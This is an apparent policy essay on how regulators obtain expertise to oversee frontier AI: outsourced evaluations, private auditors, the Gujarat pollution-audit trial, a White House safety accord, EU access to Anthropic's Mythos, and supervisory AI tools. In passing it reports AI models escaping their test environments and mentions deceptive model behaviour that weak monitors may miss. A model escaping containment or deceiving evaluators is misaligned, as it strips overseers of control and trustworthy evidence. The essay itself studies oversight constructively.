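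An official has to interpret these results with care. A score of 67 percent shows that a model knows a lot of chemistry, but not how much that knowledge would help a beginner who could also search the internet. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who don't, as in the uplift studies the AI Office can order from its contractors. How often a model answers rather than refuses is more useful to a regulator, because a company can change it by improving its safeguards.

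Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also offers to build similar tests for any subject the government cares about. Under this type of research agreement, a federal agency can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so Scale presumably hopes for a better reputation and later contracts. Meta, whose models a government might test, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced DualChem. But CAISI needs its own staff to check which questions went into the test and how Scale scored the answers. Otherwise, a competitor of Meta that did badly could reasonably question the result.

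### Hospitals, highways and the Commission

Contracts for AI testing are too new to show whether buying expertise works. Studies of consultants in other public services give some indication, though most of those consultants advised on management or designed roads.

*The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) compared spending on management consultants with efficiency at 120 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years. Some trusts benefited, but on average higher spending went with lower efficiency, at an estimated cost of £10,600 per trust per year on top of the fees. That is a tiny amount for a hospital, but hospitals often hire consultants to save money, so even a small loss is a poor return.

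The consultants may not have caused the inefficiency, because a trust whose finances are getting worse has more reason to hire them. Following the same trusts over time only partly solves this problem. The study is also about general management advice rather than technical expertise. A hospital manager can probably reorganise a ward without a consultant, but an agency with no virologist cannot assess a biological threat on its own.

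In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Liscow, Nober and Slattery examined why American roads cost more to resurface in some states than in others. They surveyed highway officials and construction companies nationwide and combined the answers with cost data from individual projects. A state that relied on consultants one standard deviation more than another had costs almost 20 percent higher. The quality of a state's own staff seemed to matter at least as much. Costs were almost 30 percent higher where respondents rated the staff neutral than where they rated them moderately good.

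These findings are also correlations, and a shortage of state engineers may explain both the use of consultants and the high prices. If it does, an AI agency that hires contractors because it has no experts is also likely to get poor value from them. The findings fit the study of US federal contracts by Decarolis and colleagues, in which more competent bureaus had fewer delays and cost overruns.

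In *External Consultants at the European Commission* (2022), the European Court of Auditors examined how the AI Office's parent institution uses consultants. The Commission signed contracts worth about €2.7 billion between 2017 and 2020 for consultancy, studies, evaluations and research. The auditors found significant gaps in its rules for using outside firms. The Commission did not sufficiently monitor the risks of conflicts of interest or of depending on a few suppliers, and it could not show that it was getting the best value. The auditors did not conclude that it should stop using consultants.

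### Does outsourcing make officials less skilled?

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that organisations learn by doing, so a government that repeatedly outsources a task loses the ability to do it. It then needs consultants for the next project too, and eventually cannot judge what they deliver. On this view, using contractors to cover a shortage of experts makes the shortage worse over time.

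None of the three studies measured officials' skill before and after a period of outsourcing, so none directly tested whether outsourcing erodes it. The hospital study is about efficiency. The highway study is consistent with the argument, but also with a simpler explanation, that states lose engineers to retirement or budget cuts and then hire consultants to replace them. The auditors identified dependence as a risk but did not measure how much skill the Commission had lost. The claim is plausible but unproven. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that public bodies with weak staff tend to get worse results when they buy from outside.

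The argument also assumes that the agency had skill to lose. The AI Office never had a team of biological weapons experts that its contract with FAR.AI could replace. A new agency can even learn from a contract if its officials take part in the workshops, keep the test software and run the next evaluation themselves. If they only receive a finished report, they will have to buy another one when the next model comes out.

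Mazzucato and Collington themselves accept that governments will sometimes use outside help, and propose that contracts should include learning and a planned end. The AI Office's tender partly does this by requiring joint workshops, a reference procedure and tools for the Commission's own tests. Whether any expertise remains after three years depends on the Office having staff with the time and background to take over the work. Test tools also go out of date, and an official who has only learned to operate the current version won't be able to adapt it to a model with new abilities.

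### Checking what the contractor delivers

To get good value, an agency has to be an informed buyer, with enough skill of its own to specify outside work, judge it and reject it. A report by Deloitte for the Australian government shows how badly judging the work can go.

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps impose penalties on unemployed people who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book supposedly by one of his colleagues, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

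Deloitte corrected the report in October and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model in preparing it. The new version listed 127 sources instead of 141. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

Much of the checking needed no special expertise. If it takes ten minutes to find out whether a source exists, an official could have checked all 141 sources in about three working days. The department either did not do this or did not do it carefully. Judging whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for takes more knowledge. Rudge found the first error quickly because he knew the field well enough to see that the title was odd. Even a report with perfect references can be wrong about whether a system treats people lawfully, and assessing that takes a lawyer and probably a software engineer.

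An AI evaluation needs the same kinds of checks, but a generalist can do fewer of them. An official can confirm that the contractor tested the right version and delivered every transcript. Someone with subject knowledge has to read some of the answers to find out whether the scores are right. Suppose a contractor has scored 600 answers and 10 percent of the scores are wrong. A chemist who rechecks 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a person who cannot recognise a wrong score will find none. If only 2 percent are wrong, the chemist's chance falls to 33 percent, though errors that rare would usually matter less.

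The agency could test the contractor by giving it a model whose abilities the agency already knows, without telling the contractor that it knows them, and seeing whether the evaluation finds them. It could also rerun a small part of the evaluation with different prompts. These checks can reveal a test that was too easy or a contractor who made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, which rechecking the scores would not. Both require engineers and computing power inside the agency, and the contract has to give the agency the test code and the right to withhold payment for poor work.

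These checks also affect how the contractor behaves. If cutting corners saves it €40,000 and getting caught would lose it a €100,000 payment, it gains on average by cutting corners whenever the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. Concern for its reputation may keep it honest, but an agency that can't spot bad work does little to establish that reputation.

Being an informed buyer takes far fewer people than doing all the work in-house. For its safety contracts, the AI Office might manage with one or two experts on each of the five risks and a few engineers for the testing software, perhaps a dozen people in all. That is nearly a third of the safety unit, but they could also read companies' reports and question their evidence. If the Office hired a second consultant to evaluate the first, it would still need someone on staff who could judge the second opinion.

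The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to judge the advice it buys, because it runs risk assessments itself. A notice on the British procurement site Find a Tender records that it paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its risk assessment methods. Its staff can argue with the reviewer and reject advice that would not work. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) also describes a £720,000 British government contract with a specialist organisation to recruit the experts needed for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence.

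Ireland had less expertise to draw on when it bought advice about its central AI office. In October 2025 its enterprise department awarded a contract for a plan to establish the coordinating authority that the AI Act requires, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan to establish coordinating regulator/Authority*. The consultants may well have produced a good plan, but many of the people best placed to judge it, such as engineers who know what a testing team needs, would join only once the authority existed. A government in that position could borrow a few specialists from a university or another country's institute before it signs the contract, and ask them to help write the specification and review the result.

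## Can private auditors replace government experts?

Private auditors usually work for the company they check, whereas contractors work for the regulator, which can reject what they deliver. Some proposals would also let private bodies write the detailed rules, so that officials would supervise a few auditors instead of examining AI models themselves.

With private auditing, government would need fewer experts, but it would still need some. In the best available experiment, on pollution auditors in India, private auditors were far more truthful when the factories no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated some of their measurements. Repeating measurements of AI systems takes skill, so government would need experts who can do it.

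### The case for private regulators

A private firm can pay engineers a market salary, hire people of any nationality and make an offer within days, whereas the EU's AI Office took about 18 months to find a head for its safety unit. A firm can also share specialists among many clients and countries, so it could give full-time work to a biosecurity expert whom no single agency could keep busy. A private firm is also further from politics, because the White House can't dismiss its head as it dismissed the director of the government's own testing centre.

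*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops this case into a full system, which the pair first proposed in 2019. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. They argue that legislatures and agencies struggle to translate legal requirements into technical ones quickly, which is why almost all governments that regulate AI have turned to outside standard-setting bodies. But many of the choices these bodies make involve values, such as how much risk to accept for more efficiency, and voters cannot remove their members.

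In a regulatory market, the government first sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that disadvantage one group without justification. Private regulators must show that their methods achieve the outcome to get a licence. The government requires the companies it wants to regulate to buy a licensed regulator's services. It also audits the regulators against the outcomes and sets rules to keep them competing honestly.

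The private regulator does the daily work. Like an agency, it can write requirements, monitor companies and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark also expect it to invent better tools. A bank regulator, for instance, could build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and checks how well its AI handled them. They consider such tools essential and think governments are unlikely to build them. A private regulator could also sell its services in many countries, adapting them to the terms of each licence.

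The plan relies on competition to reward better regulation. Suppose regulator A charges a company €2 million a year and requires it to spend €20 million on safeguards, while regulator B charges €1 million and requires €5 million. The company saves €16 million by choosing B. B may have found a cheaper way to achieve the same outcome, which is what the market is meant to reward, or it may just be lenient. The company saves the same amount either way, so the government has to measure the outcome to find out which is true.

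### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer of advanced AI could join one. The body would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

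Ball argues mainly that private bodies can adapt faster than government. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many governments' thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the usual first stage. An agency generally needs a formal procedure to change such a threshold, while a private body could revise its own standard in weeks. Because nobody knows which approach will work best, Ball wants several bodies to try different standards, prices and ways of checking compliance at the same time. He would have them oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because companies change more slowly than their models. The bodies could also pass safety research between competitors that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

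Private bodies would find it easier to hire than government does, but perhaps by less than it appears. They would escape government pay scales but would compete with the AI companies for the same people. Suppose three certifiers each need 30 specialists who cost $500,000 a year. If six developers split the bill equally, each pays $7.5 million, which the largest can easily afford. But because each competing certifier needs its own staff, the three would need 90 specialists with an already scarce skill. That is almost as many technical staff as the UK AI Security Institute has after three years of hiring.

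The legal protection also weakens companies' incentive to buy safeguards. A company that is liable for misuse has reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the damages it prevents. A certified company no longer pays those damages, so it will buy the safeguard mainly if the certifier requires it. Ball's proposal includes measures to prevent a race to the bottom, in which certifiers attract customers by lowering their standards. Those measures will work only if the officials who oversee the certifiers can recognise when a standard has become too low.

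### What officials would still have to know

Both proposals require officials to know which outcomes they can measure. Fraud is fairly easy to measure. If one bank's software approves 1,000 fraudulent payments in every 100,000 and another's approves 1,200, the gap is too large to be chance. Disasters are much harder because they are rare. Suppose the companies under a careful regulator together have a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, and those under a lax regulator have a 2 percent chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 90 percent chance. The government could judge the regulators by their clients' test results instead, but it would need someone who knows whether those tests predict disasters.

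Officials also have to notice when a licensed private regulator is lax. Pass rates alone can't show this, because a regulator whose clients all pass may have safe clients or easy tests, and one that fails a third of its clients may be stricter or have worse clients. To find out, officials could have two regulators test the same model, or repeat some of the tests themselves.

Officials may find it hard to revoke a private regulator's licence even when they know it is lax. If the regulator oversaw four of the six largest developers, all four would need a new one at once, the remaining regulators might not have enough staff, and the developers would warn that the government was halting the industry. To make the threat of revocation believable, the government would need evidence that could survive in court and probably a public team that could take over for a few months. The FAA had the power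 to take certification work back from Boeing's employees, but it did not know enough about the 737 MAX's flight-control software to see that it should.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution control board. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the board to test an alternative in a two-year trial at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

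The new rules assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a friendly one. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff returned to the plants and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

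Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. They knew how to measure smoke, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports. An AI auditor with excellent engineers could also produce a misleading report if the client decides whether to rehire it.

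Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the board could order a plant to close and used its harshest penalties on extreme polluters. Better audits might have achieved much less if the board had been unable to act on them.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The higher fee alone may have made some auditors more careful. The researchers also organised the repeat measurements, which a busy agency might do less thoroughly. Over a longer period, auditors might find ways to influence the people who check them. Still, the board found the results convincing enough to extend random assignment to auditors across the state in 2015.

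The same four researchers later found that officials' knowledge mattered too. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat, but compliance improved only slightly. They attribute the small effect to the extra inspections being spread at random, while officials had already been using their discretion to find the worst polluters. An AI regulator that assigned audits by lottery would want some experts free to investigate whatever looked suspicious.

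### Copying the Gujarat rules for AI

An AI regulator would not need many engineers to copy the changes to hiring and payment. Officials could draw auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, if the legislature gave them the power. The lottery would need some adjustments because few firms can test a model for biological risks, and a developer could reasonably object to giving an auditor linked to a competitor access to its model's weights. The regulator could keep a separate list for each kind of test, vet the firms for security and let developers object to a clear conflict of interest. It would also have to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they might audit, because a developer could otherwise reward a friendly auditor with a consulting contract.

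To check private auditors by repeating their work, the government would still need most of the expertise required to do the audits itself. In Gujarat, a technician could repeat a reading by returning to the same chimney with standard instruments. To repeat an AI evaluation, a tester needs the same version of the model, the auditor's code, computing power and enough skill to judge whether the auditor tried hard enough. If ten companies each release three major models a year, as in the example for the AI Office, the government would need 60 full-time testers to run every evaluation but only 12 to repeat a fifth of them. Private auditors could therefore reduce the number of government testers by four-fifths, but the remaining 12 would need to be about as skilled as the auditors.

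The regulator might also have to check more than a fifth of the work, because few companies develop the most advanced models and an auditor might have only two clients. If it falsifies both reports, the chance that officials will repeat at least one of them is just 36 percent, compared with 96 percent for an auditor who falsifies 15 reports a year (1 − 0.8¹⁵). Repeating half of all evaluations would raise the 36 percent chance to 75 percent, but in the previous example this would take 30 testers instead of 12.

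In one way, AI models are easier to re-check than chimneys. Smoke changes from day to day, so two honest audits of the same chimney can give different results. A saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can run exactly the same test, apart from some randomness in the model's answers.

However, a good instrument can measure how much a chimney pollutes, while a test of dangerous abilities shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Two weak teams can therefore agree on a score that is far too low. If the regulator paid auditors for matching its own results, as the Gujarat trial did in its second year, it could be paying them to repeat its mistakes. A bonus for demonstrating any dangerous ability that the regulator's own testers missed might work better.

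### Which tests should stay public?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems from other industries in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They concluded that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends on how great the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Advanced AI scores high on all three, so they want public bodies to take part directly in auditing the models that matter most for safety.

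This applies especially to "white-box" tests, which let testers examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which give them part of that access. Private firms under public oversight could handle "black-box" tests, where testers see only the model's answers to their questions. These firms could also audit a company's management and security, as private auditors already do in many industries.

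Under this division, the government would still need many experts. *Public vs Private Bodies* estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The AI Office's two enforcement units had 71 people in August 2026.

The argument relies on comparisons with other industries, since no government has tried both arrangements for AI and measured the results. Keeping the most sensitive tests inside government makes sense, because each additional organisation that holds a model's weights is another place a spy could steal them from. But a black-box test, which doesn't require the weights, can mislead if the model refuses dangerous questions that it could answer. A private auditor could reasonably test how easily users get past the safeguards of the version on sale, while a government team tests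 the version without them. The government team's results would show whether the private tests were missing something.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company should have controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

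The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have its board committee meet. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

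The companies will write the standards themselves. The January deadline applies to each company's internal standards, and the six have also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices. A company may therefore choose its auditor before it has finished the rules that the auditor will apply, and could ask the auditor to help write them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the auditor helped design the controls it is reviewing. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably benefit from stricter qualifications for auditors.

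Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not specify who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give specialists two months and full access to attack its models, another could pay an accounting firm to confirm that it had a written safety policy, and both could say they had kept their promise. Desai argues that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and evidence. She also wants auditors to disclose commercial ties, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews.

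None of the accord's four layers gives a public body the job of checking the auditors, whose reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration also announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He told reporters that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine such complex models. If he is right, a poorly qualified auditor could easily miss a serious problem, and a board committee without technical members might not notice.

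The accord resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one, because the companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody has to repeat the tests. But AI companies may have more use for an honest audit than the factories did, because a developer may not know everything its model can do, while a factory owner can usually find out how much the factory pollutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that wants to avoid another such incident has reason to hire people who will find the flaws, but less reason to let them publish their findings, especially just before a launch.

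The accord could also lead to stronger rules. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". The United States already has a model for checking auditors. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The law also barred those firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

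CAISI could begin on a small scale before Congress acts by repeating one evaluation from each company's first audit. At 100 person-days per evaluation, this would take three people working for a year. The companies would have to agree, and the administration might not let the centre publish the results.

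## What happens when governments depend on the AI companies they oversee?

A government team that wants to repeat an auditor's tests needs access to the model, and outside the EU it usually has to ask the company for that access. Governments also buy AI from the same few developers for everyday office work, and some regulators have started using it for supervision. These arrangements save agencies time and money, but they can leave a company with some control over what officials learn about its products.

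### Waiting for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it let selected organisations, eventually about 200, test a preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. European officials wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to take part. ENISA helps EU countries defend their computer systems but does not enforce the AI Act.

IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models shortly after Anthropic declined to meet MEPs and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

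Anthropic and the EU still had to agree on terms. The EU also had to arrange secure access at its own end, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Then, in June, a US export order shut ENISA out, though some companies that had tested Mythos early, including Cisco, kept access to the preview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

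ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It could use the model only for defensive purposes and did not get the latest version, 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said UK AISI had not received 5.1 either.

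Five months passed between Anthropic's announcement and ENISA's first tests. Open-weight models can now catch up with closed models at hacking in about that time. Anthropic, the US government and the EU's own lack of preparation all contributed to the delay, but it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

The restriction to defensive use could also limit what ENISA learns. To find out how much a model would help an attacker, testers have to ask it to attack something, even if only a practice network. Anthropic's terms might rule that out, depending on their wording.

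An agency that relies on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. There is little sign of this in Britain, where UK AISI has published unwelcome findings and companies have kept inviting it back. Competition between developers also helps agencies, because refusing to let them test a model looks worse once a rival has agreed. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as Mythos 5.

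### What changes when access is compulsory

Unlike ENISA, the AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's regulation lets officials request the same access that the company's own employees have, and lets them inspect and change the system's state while using it. The company must meet a deadline and remove any technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

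Limits on how many messages testers can send to a model can greatly slow a test. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the testers try each one 50 times, and each attempt takes 20 messages, for a total of 100,000 messages. If the company allows 1,000 a day, the test takes 100 days, and a team that depends on the company's permission would probably run a smaller one. The AI Office can insist on a higher limit. It would also have good grounds to reject an old version of the model or a ban on simulated attacks if either kept it from answering its question.

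In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. To produce that evidence quickly, it would probably need people who can test the model.

These powers would not have solved all of ENISA's problems, because they belong to the Commission and cover only compliance checks and investigations of systemic risk. Under the European Commission's text of the Act, the AI Office must also consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model. A cybersecurity agency that wants to use Mythos to look for flaws in hospital software would still have to ask Anthropic for access.

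It is also unclear whether the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos 5. Techzine reports that after the American restrictions ended, Anthropic offered the model only to approved US organisations. Anthropic could therefore argue that Mythos 5 was not on the EU market. The Commission could reply that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells widely, is the same model with more restrictions. If the US government banned foreign access again, Anthropic could not obey both the ban and a Commission demand for access. The Commission could fine the company, but a fine would not give its testers access to the model.

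The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. This makes sense, because a company that knows it can be forced to give access to its model has less reason to draw out negotiations. But the company also has to believe that the AI Office could use that access. The Commission is developing a secure testing platform with ENISA and its own research centre, due by the end of 2026. Until the platform is ready, the Office may have trouble finding a safe place to run a model whose weights it has the right to demand.

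### Claims that buyers could not check

Studies of how governments buy AI suggest that many officials cannot tell when they should refuse a purchase, so governments may have less leverage as customers than might be expected.

*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) examines two lists of checks that officials make before buying an AI system, one from a Canadian government directive and the other from the World Economic Forum. The researchers discussed the lists with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, though they do not say how many. They concluded that a checklist reminds an expert what to look for but does not turn a generalist into an expert.

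One of their examples is a system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Suppose it assesses 1,000 black and 1,000 white offenders and is wrong about 100 people in each group. The vendor can truthfully report 90 percent accuracy for both. But if 80 of the mistakes about black offenders wrongly label them high-risk, compared with 20 of the mistakes about white offenders, the system treats the groups very differently. An official who compares only the accuracy figures would miss this and approve the system.

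Zick and colleagues also asked a Harvard laboratory to look for ways a vendor could follow the World Economic Forum's list and still defeat its purpose. For instance, a vendor could claim that its algorithm is too complex to explain. A buyer who knows little about machine learning might accept this, even though a much simpler model is often just as accurate. The exercise identified possible tactics but did not measure how often vendors try them.

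Interviews with American officials show some of these problems in practice. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for a standard measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give people false information.

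The cities often did not get the information. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to answer basic questions, such as whether they would train their models on the city's data or how accurate a system was for different groups of people. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could try the product, and three of the employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared.

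An engineer can interpret a vendor's performance figures, but getting the vendor to disclose them requires someone with the authority to reject the purchase. In one city with a mandatory AI review, an IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic facts about its performance "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities lacked that authority, and purchases often went ahead even when vendors fell short of the city's standards.

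Many purchases also bypassed review. City employees could often buy cheap tools with a government payment card, and they might adopt free ones without involving the purchasing department. Zick and colleagues describe a city that used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The study covered just one square, so it cost too little to go through the full purchasing process. AI can also arrive in an update to software that a city already uses, and six of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed said they had difficulty switching such features off.

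The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. Smaller cities, which have fewer specialists, may well do worse. The study also covers city buyers rather than AI regulators, though both have to judge a company's account of its own product.

### A dollar a year

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price to agencies, Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered 18 months of its Grok models for 42 cents.

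The GSA had leverage over the price because it negotiated for the whole government and made several companies compete. The companies presumably expected to earn the money back later, once employees were used to the products.

If an agency has 10,000 employees and moving each of them to a different AI assistant costs $300 in training and lost time, switching would cost $3 million. The existing supplier could therefore charge up to $3 million more than a competitor before the agency had a financial reason to leave. If half the staff already used the competitor's product, the figure would fall to $1.5 million. Buying from several companies therefore protects an agency if its staff actually use more than one product. The best evidence of lock-in will be what agencies pay once the introductory prices end.

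In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase the products out, which suggests that Claude had become hard to remove in places. Dependence on Anthropic did not stop the government from acting against it, but the government used its leverage to try to loosen the company's restrictions rather than to learn more about the safety of its models.

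Britain signed broader, vaguer memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both covered possible uses of the company's models in public services and cooperation with UK AISI. Neither was legally binding, so the government cannot enforce them if a company stops cooperating.

The department that signed these agreements was also the institute's parent department at the time, so a harsh test result could have embarrassed the department's partners. There is no sign in the institute's published findings that this softened them. In July 2025 the government also announced that Google Cloud would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills. People who learn on one company's products may find it harder to switch to another's, and courses on using AI assistants don't teach the skills needed to test them.

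### Supervisors that use AI

AI could also make regulators less dependent on scarce experts by doing some of the experts' work. Most of the evidence so far comes from finance. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report a 2025 survey of 148 financial supervisors. Only about three of them (2 percent) were using generative AI in a sustained way. Another 16 percent had deployed it in a limited way, and 16 percent were running pilots. The rest were still exploring it or did not think it applied to their work yet. By comparison, 30 percent of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.

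Older kinds of AI are more common. A catalogue of supervisory technology lists 304 tools that involve AI, and 61 percent of them are in use. The company that owns the catalogue helped write the article and benefits if the market grows, but some of the examples are quite specific. Italy's financial markets regulator, Consob, worked with the University of Trento on a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. The tool cut analysis time from four hours to ten minutes. An unnamed central bank uses an AI agent to identify risks at the firms it supervises, which has shortened a review from a week to less than a day.

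AI tools that speed up government reviews are an improvement only if they are accurate enough. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help them review documents and choose sites to inspect. The following month, CNN reported that employees said Elsa sometimes invented studies. A reviewer who knows the research can quickly spot a fake study, but one who relies on Elsa for that knowledge may miss it.

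An AI regulator may find such a tool most useful for reading test transcripts. Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts and an expert needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 104 eight-hour days. If the tool flags 300 as suspicious, the expert could read those and a random 500 of the others in about eight days.

Reading the 500 unflagged transcripts is the only way to find out what the tool misses. If it has overlooked a problem in 1 percent of the unflagged transcripts, a sample of 500 will almost certainly include at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent). The tool could greatly reduce the hours of expert work a regulator needs, but a test about chemical weapons would still need a chemist to read the sample.

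### When the tool comes from a regulated company

The AI Office regulates OpenAI, unlike a bank supervisor that uses ChatGPT. If the office used an OpenAI model to assess OpenAI's own reports, the company would be supplying the tool used to examine it. This could cause problems even if the company did not cheat. A model may miss the same kinds of mistakes as a closely related one, and an update during an investigation could change the results. If the tool runs on the company's servers, the company might also be able to see what officials are looking for.

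An engineer at the agency could test the tool by planting flaws in reports. If it finds 18 of 20 flaws in other companies' reports but only 11 of 20 in its own developer's, the agency should not use it to review that developer's reports, at least until someone has worked out why. The planted flaws have to be realistic, so whoever writes them has to know how a weak evaluation can be made to look convincing.

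The agency could also use a second tool from another developer. If each tool misses 10 percent of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of flaws will get past both. But if the tools were trained on similar data and make the same mistakes, 10 percent could get past both, and the second tool would add nothing. To find out how much their mistakes overlap, the agency has to compare them on cases where it already knows the answer.

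An agency can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no company can watch or change it. Fernández and colleagues found that some financial supervisors prefer open models and in-house development because they want control over their data and fear being tied to one vendor. But the agency then has to maintain the system itself, and an open model weaker than the one it is examining may miss the most sophisticated deceptive behavior.

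AI would therefore replace generalists more easily than technical specialists. It can do much of a regulator's routine reading, but the remaining work, such as planting realistic flaws and explaining odd results, suits the engineers and scientists whom agencies already find hardest to hire.

### Does buying AI teach officials how it works?

Supporters of government AI purchases can reply that officials learn about the technology by using it. Officials who have seen their own agency's chatbot give a made-up answer may ask better questions when a company says its model is reliable. On this view, a regulator that avoids using AI companies' products gives up an easy way to gain experience with them.

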